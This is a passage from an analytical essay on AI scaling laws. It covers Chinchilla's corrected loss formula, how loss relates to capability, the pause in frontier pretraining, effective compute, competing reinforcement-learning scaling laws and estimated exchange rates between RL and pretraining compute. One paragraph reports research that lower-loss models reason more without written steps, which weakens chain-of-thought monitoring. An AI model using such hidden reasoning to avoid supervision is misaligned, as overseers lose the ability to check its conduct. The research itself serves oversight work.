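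Compute stayed on the horizontal axis, but anyone who had used parameter count as the input measure had to replace it, because a model had outperformed one four times its size. The evidence for the new recipe was strong, although it included only two large training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw some curvature at high compute budgets, which suggested that even their recommended models might be too large.

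Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found a mistake in the fitted formula. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the formula matched them poorly. Its uncertainty ranges were also so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs. The fitting program had stopped too early, as the original researchers confirmed, and the published exponents had lost accuracy in rounding. The corrected formula is

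L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The correction made the main recommendation more consistent. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla had used 20, which agreed with the 2022 study's two other methods. The new fit also gives about 20. Applying it to the two models shows why Chinchilla did better (the figures are rounded).

| Loss above the floor | Gopher | Chinchilla |
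|---|---|---|
| From limited model size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| From limited text | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Total | 0.182 | 0.157 |

With the corrected floor, another tenfold increase in compute, divided well between model size and training data, would cut Chinchilla's loss above the floor by about a third, from 0.157 to 0.104. That would reduce its total loss by less than 3 percent, while the 2020 formula predicts a reduction of 11 percent. The uncorrected fit puts Chinchilla's total loss at 1.92 and the corrected one at 1.97, so the error in the fit was about as large as the predicted gain from ten times the compute.

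Researchers are still revising Chinchilla's formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) refits it to the original Chinchilla runs and judges it "not a great predictive model" of larger ones. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with an alternative on several sets of runs. On one full set, both formulas explained more than 99 percent of the variation. But when extrapolated to larger models, Chinchilla's formula had about three times the error of the alternative, though the two did about equally badly on the most distant runs.

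### Loss and ability

The philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes three meanings of scaling: the fitted relation between compute and loss, the yearly growth in the compute that companies use for pretraining, and the practical value of each tenfold increase. He thinks the fitted relation may well have held while the other two declined. The relation can hold exactly even if companies stop adding compute or customers see little improvement.

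It was uncertain from the start whether lower loss would lead to better results on useful tasks. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers still needed to check this, and warned that a smooth loss curve could hide sudden changes in ability. Chinchilla later did better than Gopher on average across the 57 MMLU subjects, but worse in four of them, including college mathematics and formal logic.

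OpenAI's later models are a harder test. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists approximate figures from Kaplan's response to OpenAI's loss data. These figures add o1 and GPT-4.5 to the earlier comparison of GPT-4o and o3.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but ranks below both reasoning models, which had extensive RL. It beats GPT-4o, the other model without extensive RL, which suggests that lower loss helps when later training is similar. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

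Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the size of this effect for open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability rose over time at 52 percent of the rate among the best open-weight models (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). The result was similar whether he measured loss on code or on web text. He isn't sure that it applies to the leading closed models, but if it does, a forecaster who predicted loss exactly would still miss about half of the progress in capability.

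Loss remains useful for a more limited purpose, and Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it can also drift as a measure, because a developer can change the number by altering the mix of training text or the format of the test. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels.

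### GPT-4.5 and the pause in pretraining

Until 2025, OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more compute for each new generation of GPT than for the previous one. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was an intermediate step that many people found disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Epoch AI's Josh You believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

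If the scaling law had failed, loss should be well above the predicted curve. Loss on OpenAI's own code fell about 4 percent, from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.876 for GPT-4.5, with roughly ten times the compute by outside estimates. The 2020 formula would have predicted a fall of 11 percent, but a formula with a floor predicts only a few percent for models this good. The comparison is rough because nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor for its code, and the two models differed in more than compute. Still, it gives little reason to think the scaling law suddenly broke.

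A shortage of text could also have caused the pause. By Hoffmann and colleagues' projections, a run of 10^27 operations needs roughly 60 trillion tokens, more than 40 times what Chinchilla used. If developers run out of good text, the last term of the formula stops shrinking. With 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would remain 0.075 above the floor. The law predicts this kind of stall, so the stall wouldn't refute the law, but it would invalidate a forecast that assumed the supply of text would keep growing along with compute.

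The evidence for cost is more direct. You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 processors at the start of 2025 and would have needed to use around half of them for three months to train a model with 10^27 operations. It also needed processors to answer users' questions and run experiments. A hundredfold increase every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. A hundredfold increase every three years would still require nearly fivefold annual growth.

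OpenAI also had a cheaper way to improve its models. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from RL and other training after pretraining. The table of losses fits this account. Larger-scale pretraining put GPT-4.5 ten points above GPT-4o on the capability index, while o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. OpenAI would therefore have had good reason to use its scarce processors for RL even if every scaling law still held.

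But Kourabi and Patel write that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google made significant gains from larger-scale pretraining in the same period. They estimate that Google used less than 5 percent as much compute on the later training of Gemini 2.5 Pro as on its pretraining. They also write that OpenAI had pretraining problems of its own, which it has since fixed, so part of what looked like an industry-wide limit was specific to OpenAI.

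Cost and the availability of a cheaper alternative explain most of the pause, and OpenAI's technical problems made it worse. The evidence that the scaling law stopped holding is weak. It would be stronger if other companies had also scaled up and found that their losses differed from the law's predictions. The nearest example is xAI's Grok 4, but the available evidence covers its abilities rather than its loss. According to Transformer, Grok 4 used more pretraining data than any earlier model without being markedly better than its smaller rivals. Some observers blame less efficient algorithms, so the result could reflect poor use of compute rather than a failure of the law.

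### Pretraining in 2026

Cotra and Denain found the sevenfold speed-up in OpenAI's pretraining progress by fitting two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

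The same OpenAI post forecasts further "transformative capabilities" when losses reach 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take five or six months at the 2026 rate, but around three years at the earlier rate. The forecast specifies its metric and threshold in advance, which is a strength, but it can't be shown to be wrong until someone defines "transformative".

The acceleration shows that pretraining is again a source of large gains, but not that the old scaling law has held, because OpenAI plotted loss against dates rather than compute. A steeper line could come from more compute, better algorithms or better text. The fast period is also less than a year long, and Cotra and Denain located its start by finding the break that best fitted the data. The earlier rate has a much longer record, though it may no longer be relevant.

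Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models with a lower pretraining loss were also better at reasoning without writing out intermediate steps. Some changes to a model's architecture helped too. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between loss and this ability.

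This result helps explain why loss seems to predict ability well in some comparisons and poorly in others. A general capability index includes gains from RL and long written reasoning, neither of which changes the pretraining loss. A test without written steps excludes many of those gains. Loss therefore tracks ability more closely when the measure of ability depends mainly on pretraining. The result is unwelcome in one respect, because developers read the written steps to check what a model is doing, and a model that needs fewer of them is harder to supervise.

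### Effective compute

Physical compute leaves out improvements in training methods. Many forecasters therefore use effective compute, which is the number of operations performed multiplied by the algorithm's efficiency relative to a reference algorithm. If a new method reaches the old method's loss with half the compute, each of its operations counts double.

According to the corrected formula, a developer using Chinchilla's balance of model size and training text could have matched Gopher's loss with about 43 percent of Gopher's compute. Chinchilla used about the same physical compute as Gopher, but its better balance gave it 2.3 times as much effective compute.

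Effective compute is a sensible measure when someone estimates the multiplier separately. Otherwise, the multiplier can be adjusted to make the law fit any result. Suppose a company uses ten times more physical compute and expects its new algorithms to be three times as efficient, for a thirtyfold increase in effective compute. With the corrected exponents, its loss above the floor should fall by 45 percent, but it falls by only 34 percent. A defender can blame the estimate of the multiplier instead of the law by saying that the new algorithms contributed nothing. Effective compute then rose only tenfold, for which the law predicts exactly a 34 percent fall. Moore's "cleverness" factor had the same weakness.

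The company could avoid this by measuring the multiplier in small runs and publishing it before the large run. But the multiplier may change with scale. Gopher's 300 billion tokens were far too few for its budget but would have been about right for a budget one-twentieth the size. A test at that smaller budget would have found almost no benefit from the Chinchilla recipe. The forecast therefore needs an error range for the multiplier as well as for the law.

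Lu separates the two by tying logical compute to a fixed reference model and using another term for how much of it the developer gets from each joule. He warns that without a fixed reference, engineering gains become hard to distinguish from bookkeeping. In his model, a developer with a constant yearly supply of physical resources cuts the loss above the floor by 14 percent in ten years if efficiency never improves, and by 25 percent if efficiency doubles every two years.

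His example of a faster rate partly undoes the separation, though. It is an estimate that algorithmic efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months, which measures how much computation a task needs, while his own efficiency term measures how much computation a joule provides. Both kinds of improvement can reduce the energy needed for progress, but an algorithm that needs fewer operations changes the relation between compute and loss, so counting it as energy efficiency hides a change in the scaling law.

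Algorithmic progress also requires compute that the usual horizontal axis leaves out. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training of released models. Final training accounted for about 23 percent of this spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. These figures measure money rather than operations, and experiments often use processors less efficiently. Much of the remaining spending went to experiments and other work that can make the next training run more efficient. If a company cut that spending to pay for one very large run, its algorithms would probably improve more slowly, and a forecast that extended past growth in effective compute would miss the slowdown.

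## Can results be predicted from reinforcement-learning compute?

The pretraining laws predict a loss that RL doesn't change, so a developer who puts most new compute into RL needs a different formula. Researchers have mainly used two, both of which relate a score, usually the share of problems a model solves on its first attempt, to the compute spent on RL. Both fit existing training runs well, but only one puts a ceiling on the score, so they can give very different forecasts for a longer run.

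### Two laws that fit the same data

The log-sigmoid law is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R(C) is the score after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the score before RL. A is the ceiling, which the score approaches as compute grows without limit. M is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. The exponent B sets how steeply the score climbs. On a logarithmic compute axis, the curve is S-shaped.

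The log-linear law is

R(C) = R₀ + k × log₂(C/S)

where k is the gain from each doubling of compute and S is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score.

Suppose a model's score starts at 0.20 and follows a log-sigmoid law with a ceiling of 0.80, an exponent of 1 and a midpoint of 100. At a compute of 50, the model has achieved a third of its possible gain of 0.60, so it scores 0.40. At 100 it has achieved half and scores 0.50, and at 200 it has achieved two-thirds and scores 0.60. A log-linear law with k = 0.10 and S = 12.5 passes through the same three points.

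| Compute | Log-sigmoid | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 400 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 800 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 1,600 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 3,200 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Past 3,200, the log-linear law predicts that the model will solve more than 100% of the problems, so the law must eventually fail. But one doubling beyond the data, the two laws still differ by only 0.02, which ordinary measurement noise can hide.

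Someone can be sure there is a ceiling without knowing where it is. A log-sigmoid law with a ceiling of 1.00, an exponent of 0.79 and a midpoint of 197 fits each of the three points to within half a percentage point, yet predicts 0.87 at 1,600. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) reports a general version of this problem with a much more flexible formula. Even in a noiseless simulation, the formula could extrapolate past a bend only if some of the fitted data came close enough to it.

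The two laws agree in the middle because an S-curve is nearly straight around its midpoint. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the log-linear law as a local approximation of the log-sigmoid one. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, derives both laws from a simplified model in which RL changes how often a language model picks each of its reasoning strategies. Its error bound grows with the square of the width of the fitted range. The proof shows why either curve fits a limited stretch of training, but not whether the fit continues beyond it.

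### A run of 100,000 GPU-hours

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest public test of the log-sigmoid law, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems kept out of training.

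They combined the settings that worked best into a recipe called ScaleRL. For the longest run, they fitted the law to results up to 50,000 GPU-hours and then continued training to 100,000. The score followed the predicted curve closely and levelled off near the fitted ceiling of 0.645.

This was an easier test than the doubling of compute suggests. On the fitted curve, with a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and an exponent of 1.70, the model had made 93 percent of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98 percent by 100,000. Even if the model had started from zero, its score would rise by only three percentage points over that stretch, and Khatri and colleagues put the error margin on the ceiling at two. Their other long tests were similar. A much larger model, Llama-4 Scout, had made about 90 percent of its gain by 16,000 GPU-hours, where the data used for its fit ended, and the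 team ran it to 45,000. These tests show that one can predict the last part of a curve after it has begun to flatten.

The forecast could still have failed. If each doubling of compute had kept raising the score as much as the one from 25,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours did, the final rise would have been more than twice as large as the law predicted. The run could also have collapsed, as several others did. The team's baseline recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and one modelled on DeepSeek's method did so after 6,000. Runs often collapsed after 10 to 15 percent of the model's answers hit the length limit. The good record of extrapolation therefore comes from stable recipes, and a forecast for a new recipe should include the chance that it will be unstable.

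The estimated ceiling depended heavily on the choice of formula. Khatri and colleagues also tried a power law with a ceiling, the usual form in pretraining. It gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, but 0.74 when they left out everything before 5,000. The log-sigmoid law gave 0.645 both times. That stability is a good reason to prefer it, although the team could already see how the run ended when they made the comparison. Their fitting program also allowed only ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, so it could not have returned 1.0. These limits probably made no difference, since 0.645 is well inside them, but anyone who reuses the program on an easier test should widen them.

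### What moves the ceiling

A ceiling sounds like a property of the model, but Khatri and colleagues moved it by changing the recipe.

| Training run | Fitted ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Same, with a larger batch | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Same as the first, with longer answers | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

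A batch is the set of attempts the model learns from in one update. Larger batches and longer answers both raised the ceiling, but the model then needed more than four times as much compute to make half of its gain. A developer who compared the recipes using little compute would have picked the wrong one.

The ceiling also depended on the loss function, which is the formula that turns scored attempts into changes to the model, and on numerical precision. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same text, and more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced the mismatch. That change alone raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Other choices, including how the team averaged the loss, normalised rewards and discouraged long answers, mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling.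 A better schedule for sharing work between processors also helped mainly with speed, because it left fewer of them idle.

The effect of a change can depend on the rest of the recipe. When the team started from the full ScaleRL recipe and undid one choice at a time, nearly all the ceilings stayed within the error margin. Removing the precision fix, which had added nine points in another recipe, made almost no difference.

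A fitted ceiling therefore predicts only where one model, with one recipe and one set of problems, will stop improving. Treating it as a limit on RL in general assumes that nobody will find a better recipe. The industry's best score could keep rising roughly log-linearly while every individual run levels off, much as computing per dollar rose through a succession of technologies. That trend would depend on researchers continuing to find new recipes, which a fit to a single run cannot predict.

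### The winning law depends on the run

The Berkeley researchers extended their two runs from step 200 to step 350. Both runs started from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. One trained on 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 in coding. The log-linear law overestimated only the run that included coding, which levelled off. The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the log-linear law, so adding about a tenth more problems was enough to change which law predicted better.

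The reliability of the forecasts also depended on the test. Both laws were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all the benchmarks, but much less so for coding and planning. This difference would have been hard to predict from the earlier fits, because on average both laws explained more than 99 percent of the variation up to step 200.

Even the unit of compute can change the predicted ceiling. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the copy with coding practice rose from 29.4 percent before RL to 36.7 percent at step 200. The fitted ceiling was 48.5 percent, almost twelve points higher, when the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours, and 38.0 percent, about one point higher, when they counted training steps. The units diverge because the model's answers get longer during training, so later steps take more GPU-hours. Either unit is reasonable, but a forecaster has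 to pick one before seeing which ceiling it gives.

For the copy trained only on mathematics, the LiveCodeBench fit put the ceiling at 100 percent, the highest value allowed, and the midpoint at around 20,000 steps, a hundred times the length of the fitted run. The data therefore contained almost no information about the ceiling.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, use a third formula, in which the share of wrong answers falls by a fixed percentage each time compute doubles:

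log L = −k × log C + E

L is the share of problems the model gets wrong, k measures how efficiently it learns, and E is a constant. The Berkeley researchers group this law with the log-linear laws, but it fits a straight line to the logarithm of the *error*, so the predicted score can never pass 100 percent. In the worked example, cutting the error by about 18 percent per doubling comes within one percentage point of all three scores. The predicted score is 0.78 at 1,600, close to the log-sigmoid law's prediction, and then rises slowly towards 1.00.

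Tan and colleagues tested their law on Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fitted it to models of up to 32 billion and used it to predict how efficiently the largest would learn. They also predicted the later steps of a run from the early ones. Both kinds of prediction were close. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. The same form of law fitted Meta's Llama models.

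These results are for held-out mathematics problems similar to those in training. The same models improved little on other subjects, and the larger ones got worse at a logic puzzle. A forecaster could predict the mathematics score almost perfectly and still misjudge how much the extra compute would help a programmer.

According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Meta announced in April 2026 that the training scores of its model Muse Spark rose log-linearly with the number of RL steps. Training scores are weaker evidence than held-out scores, because a model can improve on the tasks it practises without improving as much on new ones. And if Muse Spark's answers grew longer, as the Qwen model's did, the straight line would bend if scores were plotted against compute instead of steps.

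Shen and colleagues studied what determines the slope and height of the line. They chose chess because they could control all of a model's training data. They pretrained small models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on records of human games, and then used RL on chess puzzles. Most runs ended well before levelling off, so they fitted the log-linear law. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99 in absolute value. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster, with a correlation of 0.84. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

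RL compute alone therefore isn't enough for a forecast, because the line's starting height and slope differ between pretrained models. Shen and colleagues checked their combined law by leaving out one run at a time and predicting it from the others. This shows that the law carries over between runs of similar size, but it provides little evidence about much larger runs.

They also found that strong models neared the maximum score on easy puzzles, which made their slopes look too small, so they fitted the law to puzzles of intermediate difficulty. Progress can look log-linear when scores are far from a test's maximum, yet plateau on an easy test while the model is still improving at harder problems. Anyone who sees a plateau should check whether scores are near the test's maximum before concluding that RL has reached its limit.

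### Is it fair to pick the measure that extrapolates?

Google DeepMind's *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* contains the longest extrapolation, although it studies agents that play video games, not language models. The researchers trained agents in two games, Starpilot and Craftax, using 10^15 to 10^17 arithmetic operations. They then predicted results at 10^18 and 10^19 operations, 10 and 100 times the largest budget used to fit the predictions.

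They compared two output measures, mean return and Elo. Mean return is the average number of points an agent earns in a game. Elo is a rating system from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Since these games have only one player, the researchers had every pair of agents play the same levels and counted the agent with more points on each level as the winner.

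Elo rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute raised it by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. At 10^18 operations the predictions were off by about 40 points. At 10^19 they were about 80 points too high in both games, so an agent with the predicted rating would have beaten the real one 61 percent of the time. Extrapolations of mean return were far less accurate.

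An 80-point error is small for a hundredfold extrapolation, but in Craftax it may mean the curve is starting to flatten. An agent of the recommended size reached 2,063 at 10^18 operations and 2,186 at 10^19, a gain of 123 points where the law predicted 224. In Starpilot the gain was 210 where the law predicted 241. One comparison in each game isn't much evidence, but a forecaster who extended the Craftax line by another factor of ten should expect a larger error.

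Whether it was fair to prefer Elo to mean return depends on whether mean return could have been ruled out before the larger runs. In Craftax it could have been, because mean return didn't follow a straight line even within the fitted range. In Starpilot it fitted well within that range and failed only beyond it. Choosing Elo there because the other forecast missed is selection, like picking the one metric out of eight that survived. The researchers have a good defence, because earlier studies of board games had already found that Elo scales predictably, and a 2023 study had explained why mean return moves in jumps. They also published both results, so readers can see which forecast failed.

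The larger problem is that an Elo forecast doesn't predict how much an agent's score will improve. If one agent earns 100 points on every level, an agent that earns 101 beats it every time, and so does one that earns 1,000. Elo can therefore rise steadily whether scores are improving slightly or enormously. The largest Craftax run set a record of 54.0 percent on the game's usual score, up from a best published result of 20.6 percent, and the Elo trend could not have predicted that number. A ranking is enough for a developer choosing between two model sizes, but deciding whether an agent is good enough to use requires a forecast of the score itself.

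Khatri and colleagues made a similar choice when they fitted their law to held-out problems from the training set rather than to outside benchmarks. They think outside benchmarks may be the wrong place to look for predictable scaling. But some of their small-batch runs kept improving on the held-out problems after they had stalled on outside tests, so improvement on the predictable measure doesn't guarantee improvement on the useful one.

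The DeepMind researchers argue against expecting a scaling law in every environment. In Craftax, a larger model beat a smaller one at 10^14 operations, lost to it at 3 × 10^14 and beat it again at 10^15. The researchers suspect that the agents first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting when they discovered that entering a dungeon earned more reward. An agent that swaps one skill for another doesn't need a bigger network, so the smaller model would have benefited for a while from the extra practice it got for the same compute. Because of this reversal, the researchers left the 10^14 budget out of some of their Craftax fits.

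Language models learn many skills at once, so one skill could crowd out another in the same way. Khatri and colleagues tried only one case, joint training on mathematics and code, and both scores followed smooth curves. But two subjects are a small sample, and the Berkeley researchers found that RL on mathematics made their Qwen model worse at using software tools and following instructions.

### New abilities or old ones reweighted?

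Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a language model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often. If RL only increases the use of existing abilities, the pretrained model sets an upper limit on performance, which forecasters could estimate before RL begins by letting that model try each problem many times. If RL creates new abilities, the limit can rise during training, and a forecast fitted to the early steps may underestimate it.

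The usual evidence is Pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Shen and colleagues summarise the dispute over whether RL teaches models new skills. In 2025, Yue and colleagues argued that RL mainly strengthens existing behaviour, because pretrained models catch up with or overtake their RL-trained versions when N is large. Yuan and colleagues argued that year that RL combines old skills into new ones.

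The Berkeley researchers found both patterns in one model. These are its percentages before and after RL on mathematics.

| Test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

First-attempt scores rose everywhere, but the number of AIME problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts (Pass@1024) fell by two on the 2024 contest and rose by two on the 2025 contest. These AIME results are fragile because each contest has only 30 questions. The model had previously solved one of the two questions it lost in 2024 in only three of 1,024 attempts, and the other in only one. AIME answers are also whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 64 percent of the questions within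 1,024 attempts. BoxNet, a reasoning task that the pretrained model rarely solved, provides clearer evidence that the range of problems the model can solve has widened.

Coverage can widen without the model gaining new abilities. Suppose a problem can be solved only with a strategy that the model uses once in a hundred attempts. The model will solve it within 100 attempts 63 percent of the time. If RL makes the strategy ten times more common, success within 100 attempts is almost certain, and if RL makes it a hundred times rarer, the chance falls to 1 percent. In both cases, RL has only changed how often the model uses a strategy it already had. The Berkeley researchers prove that this reweighting alone can raise or lower Pass@N, and that the effect is largest for problems with a success rate near 1 in N.

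They also sorted the model's solutions by strategy. After RL it used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. But 13 percent of its answers used a strategy that the pretrained model hadn't used in 16 attempts at the same question. These strategies may not be new, since a strategy that a model uses 5 percent of the time will be missing from 16 attempts 44 percent of the time.

Shen and colleagues could examine RL's effect more closely in chess, because they could calculate the model's probability for every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly made correct moves that the model already favoured more likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5 percent into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. This would explain why the larger models' first-attempt scores rose while their Pass@16 hardly changed.

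Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an existing ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in a strict sense RL can only change those probabilities. In practice, nobody can use a solution that would turn up once in a billion attempts, so a model that learns to produce it reliably has gained a new ability. Even 1,024 failures in a row show only that the success rate is probably below 0.3 percent.

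For current forecasts, the dispute matters less than it seems, because training runs level off well below the limit that reweighting would impose. On AIME 2024, the Berkeley researchers' fitted ceilings for first-attempt scores were 36 to 38 percent after RL on mathematics and 46 to 47 percent after RL on mathematics and code. The pretrained model had already solved 51 percent of the questions within 16 attempts, so a procedure that only made its best attempts reliable could have beaten both ceilings. In ScaleRL, the precision fix raised the fitted ceiling by nine points, even though more exact arithmetic adds no mathematical knowledge. The training recipe therefore seems to limit these runs more than the abilities gained in pretraining do.

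### How far the tests reach

The tests of RL laws on language models cover much less ground than the tests on game-playing agents.

| Training runs | Fitted up to | Tested up to | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours | 2 |
| ScaleRL, Llama-4 Scout | 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 GPU-hours | 2.8 |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | Step 200 | Step 350 | Nearly 2 |
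| Starpilot and Craftax agents | 10^17 operations | 10^19 operations | 100 |

Pretraining laws fit much wider ranges, but that doesn't show they can predict the results of larger runs. The DeepMind researchers point out that neither the 2020 study nor the Chinchilla study checked its fitted loss formula against larger runs, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this in 2024. In this respect, Khatri and colleagues tested RL more strictly than those early studies tested pretraining, since they ran the longer training and compared it with the curve.

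The two kinds of law also rest on different data. The Chinchilla formula draws on hundreds of separate training runs, while the 100,000-hour ScaleRL forecast rests on about 75 measurements from one run. Consecutive measurements of the same model also share any chance effects particular to that run. A developer can use such a fit to decide whether to let a run continue. Forecasting next year's model also requires knowing how the ceiling and midpoint change from one model to the next, which only the much smaller studies by Tan, Shen and their colleagues have begun to measure.

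Developers increase RL compute in large steps. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold rise between OpenAI's o1 and o3. In the worked example, a developer with data up to 200 who wanted to predict the result at 2,000 would get 0.77 from one law and 0.93 from the other. Continuing the run to 800 would separate their predictions by almost seven points, enough to show which law to use, but would take four times the original compute.

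## How much reinforcement-learning compute replaces a given amount of pretraining compute?

Adding RL and pretraining compute into one total assumes that an operation of either kind improves a model equally. If one developer uses 100 units for pretraining and 1 for RL, and another uses 100 for each, the second has used about twice as much compute in total but a hundred times as much RL compute. If the second model is much better, the whole improvement will appear on a chart of total compute as the result of one doubling, and anyone who extends the line will expect the same gain from the next doubling. To put both models on one line, a forecaster needs a conversion rate, the amount of RL compute that gives the same gain as a given amount of pretraining compute. Most fitted RL laws don't provide one, because they describe a single model whose pretraining is already finished.

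### Ord's reading of the o1 charts

The best-known estimate comes from Ord's October 2025 post *How Well Does RL Scale?*, which compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. The charts show accuracy on AIME rising with RL compute and with inference compute. OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes, but Ord judged that each covered a factor of about 100. He confirmed this the next month from a labelled version of the charts, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*.

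Over that range, extra inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, or 30 points per tenfold increase. Extra RL compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining 60 points takes 3.6 tenfold increases in RL compute, or roughly 4,000-fold. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, or 15 points per tenfold increase, so 60 points takes exactly four tenfold increases. This 1.5-point difference in slope raises the estimate to 10,000-fold, more than double.

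Ord's rounding looks better if, as he presumes, the straight lines are the middle parts of S-curves. On an S-curve, it makes more sense to compare the odds of a right answer. Going from 20 to 80 percent raises the odds 16-fold, from 1:4 to 4:1, while going from 33 to 66 percent raises them about fourfold, from about 1:2 to about 2:1. A 16-fold rise is two successive fourfold rises, so RL compute must increase 100-fold twice, or 10,000-fold in total.

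OpenAI's launch video for o3 included a chart that covers a wider range of RL compute and uses another version of AIME. The score rises from about 26 to 88 percent as RL compute increases 10,000-fold. The first three tenfold increases come from training o1, and the last comes from training o3. The table gives the increase in RL compute needed to match a hundredfold increase in inference compute, as implied by each chart.

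| Chart | Counting points | Counting odds |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4,300-fold | 11,000-fold |
| o3 | 7,400-fold | 4,500-fold |

The four answers lie within a factor of three of each other, so 10,000 is a reasonable round estimate for these models on this contest. But it is sensitive to how one reads the charts. If o1's scores were read as 30 and 69 percent instead of 33 and 66, counting points would give about 1,200.

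The last step of the o3 chart may also reflect more than RL. Kourabi and Patel think o1 and o3 share a base model, but the essay *Slowdown After 2028* says o3 very likely started from the newer GPT-4.1. If so, some of the final gain came from better pretraining. Answers also tend to get longer during RL. If OpenAI let them grow while it trained o1, the RL chart already includes some of the benefit of extra inference, and RL at a fixed answer length would do worse than Ord's figure suggests.

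Ord has one comparison that avoids this second problem. o3 was trained with ten times as much RL as o1 and used about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. Increasing RL tenfold therefore had about the same effect as tripling inference, which is the same two-to-one ratio on a logarithmic scale. He found a similar gap between o3 and GPT-5 on tests of programming and graduate-level science. His rule would imply another tenfold increase in RL, but he doesn't know how much GPT-5 received, so this comparison adds little evidence.

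### The step to pretraining

To compare inference with pretraining, Ord cites a 2021 study of board games by Andy Jones and a 2023 report by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson at Epoch AI. By his account, both estimate that 1,000 times more inference compute helps about as much as 100 times more training compute. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, 100 times more pretraining compute would be worth 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

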